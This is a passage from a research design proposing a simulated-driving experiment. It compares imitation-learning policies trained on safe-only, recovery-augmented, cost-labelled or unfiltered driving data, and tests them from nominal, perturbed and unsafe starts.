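A driving simulator with random gusts would allow a fair test, since crashes there do no harm. Each step outside the lane would count as a violation, and a crash would count as an irreversible failure. The same drivers would contribute to every training set in the same proportions, and each set would contain 100,000 steps:

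1. **All data:** a random sample of all the drives.
2. **Safe only:** drives that never leave the lane.
3. **Safe plus recovery:** 90,000 steps from the safe drives and 10,000 steps of recoveries cut from the unsafe ones, each beginning when the driver starts to steer back.
4. **All data with labels:** the same drives as in the first set, with each step labeled by the cost still to come.

The researchers would train the same network on each set several times and test it from three kinds of start. In a nominal start, the car is in the middle of its lane. In a perturbed start, it is off its usual line and slightly turned, but still in the lane. In an unsafe start, it is outside the lane and heading for the guard rail, but slowly enough that a planning program can still avoid a crash.

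They would report violations, crashes and completed drives separately. From unsafe starts, they would count only the violations beyond the fewest that the planning program needed to return, because no policy can avoid those. Each view predicts a different pattern:

| View | Nominal starts | Perturbed starts | Unsafe starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data is enough | The safe-only policy has the fewest violations and crashes and completes as many drives as any other | It remains at least as safe as the others | It may crash more often, but it rarely gets into these states by itself |
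| Recoveries are needed | Adding recoveries reduces crashes without adding violations | The safe-only policy leaves the lane more often | The safe-only policy crashes much more often and completes fewer drives |
| Labels are enough | The labeled policy is as safe as the one with added recoveries | The same | It escapes as often, although nobody had to cut out the recoveries |

The policy trained on all the data without labels shows how much it learns from the drivers' mistakes. If those mistakes matter, it should leave the lane most often from nominal starts but do fairly well from unsafe ones. A fifth set, with generated recoveries in place of the recorded ones, would test whether developers need recorded ones. Those who favor generated data would expect the policy trained on this set to match the third set's policy from every start, while those who favor human recordings would expect it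 to do worse when the car starts near the rail.

If the policy trained with added recoveries completes more drives but also has more violations or crashes, the recovery data has improved its performance but made it less safe. A researcher who counted only completed drives would report this as a success.

Crashes from nominal starts may be rare, so the test needs many drives. Researchers would need about 4,700 drives per policy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between crash rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent. Crash rates also vary between training runs, which raises the number further.

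The unsafe starts also have to resemble the unsafe states that the policies reach on their own. To check this, researchers could multiply the rate at which a policy leaves its lane in nominal drives by the rate at which it crashes from the unsafe starts. If the product is far from the policy's actual crash rate in nominal drives, they should replace the staged starts with states saved from the policies' own drives.
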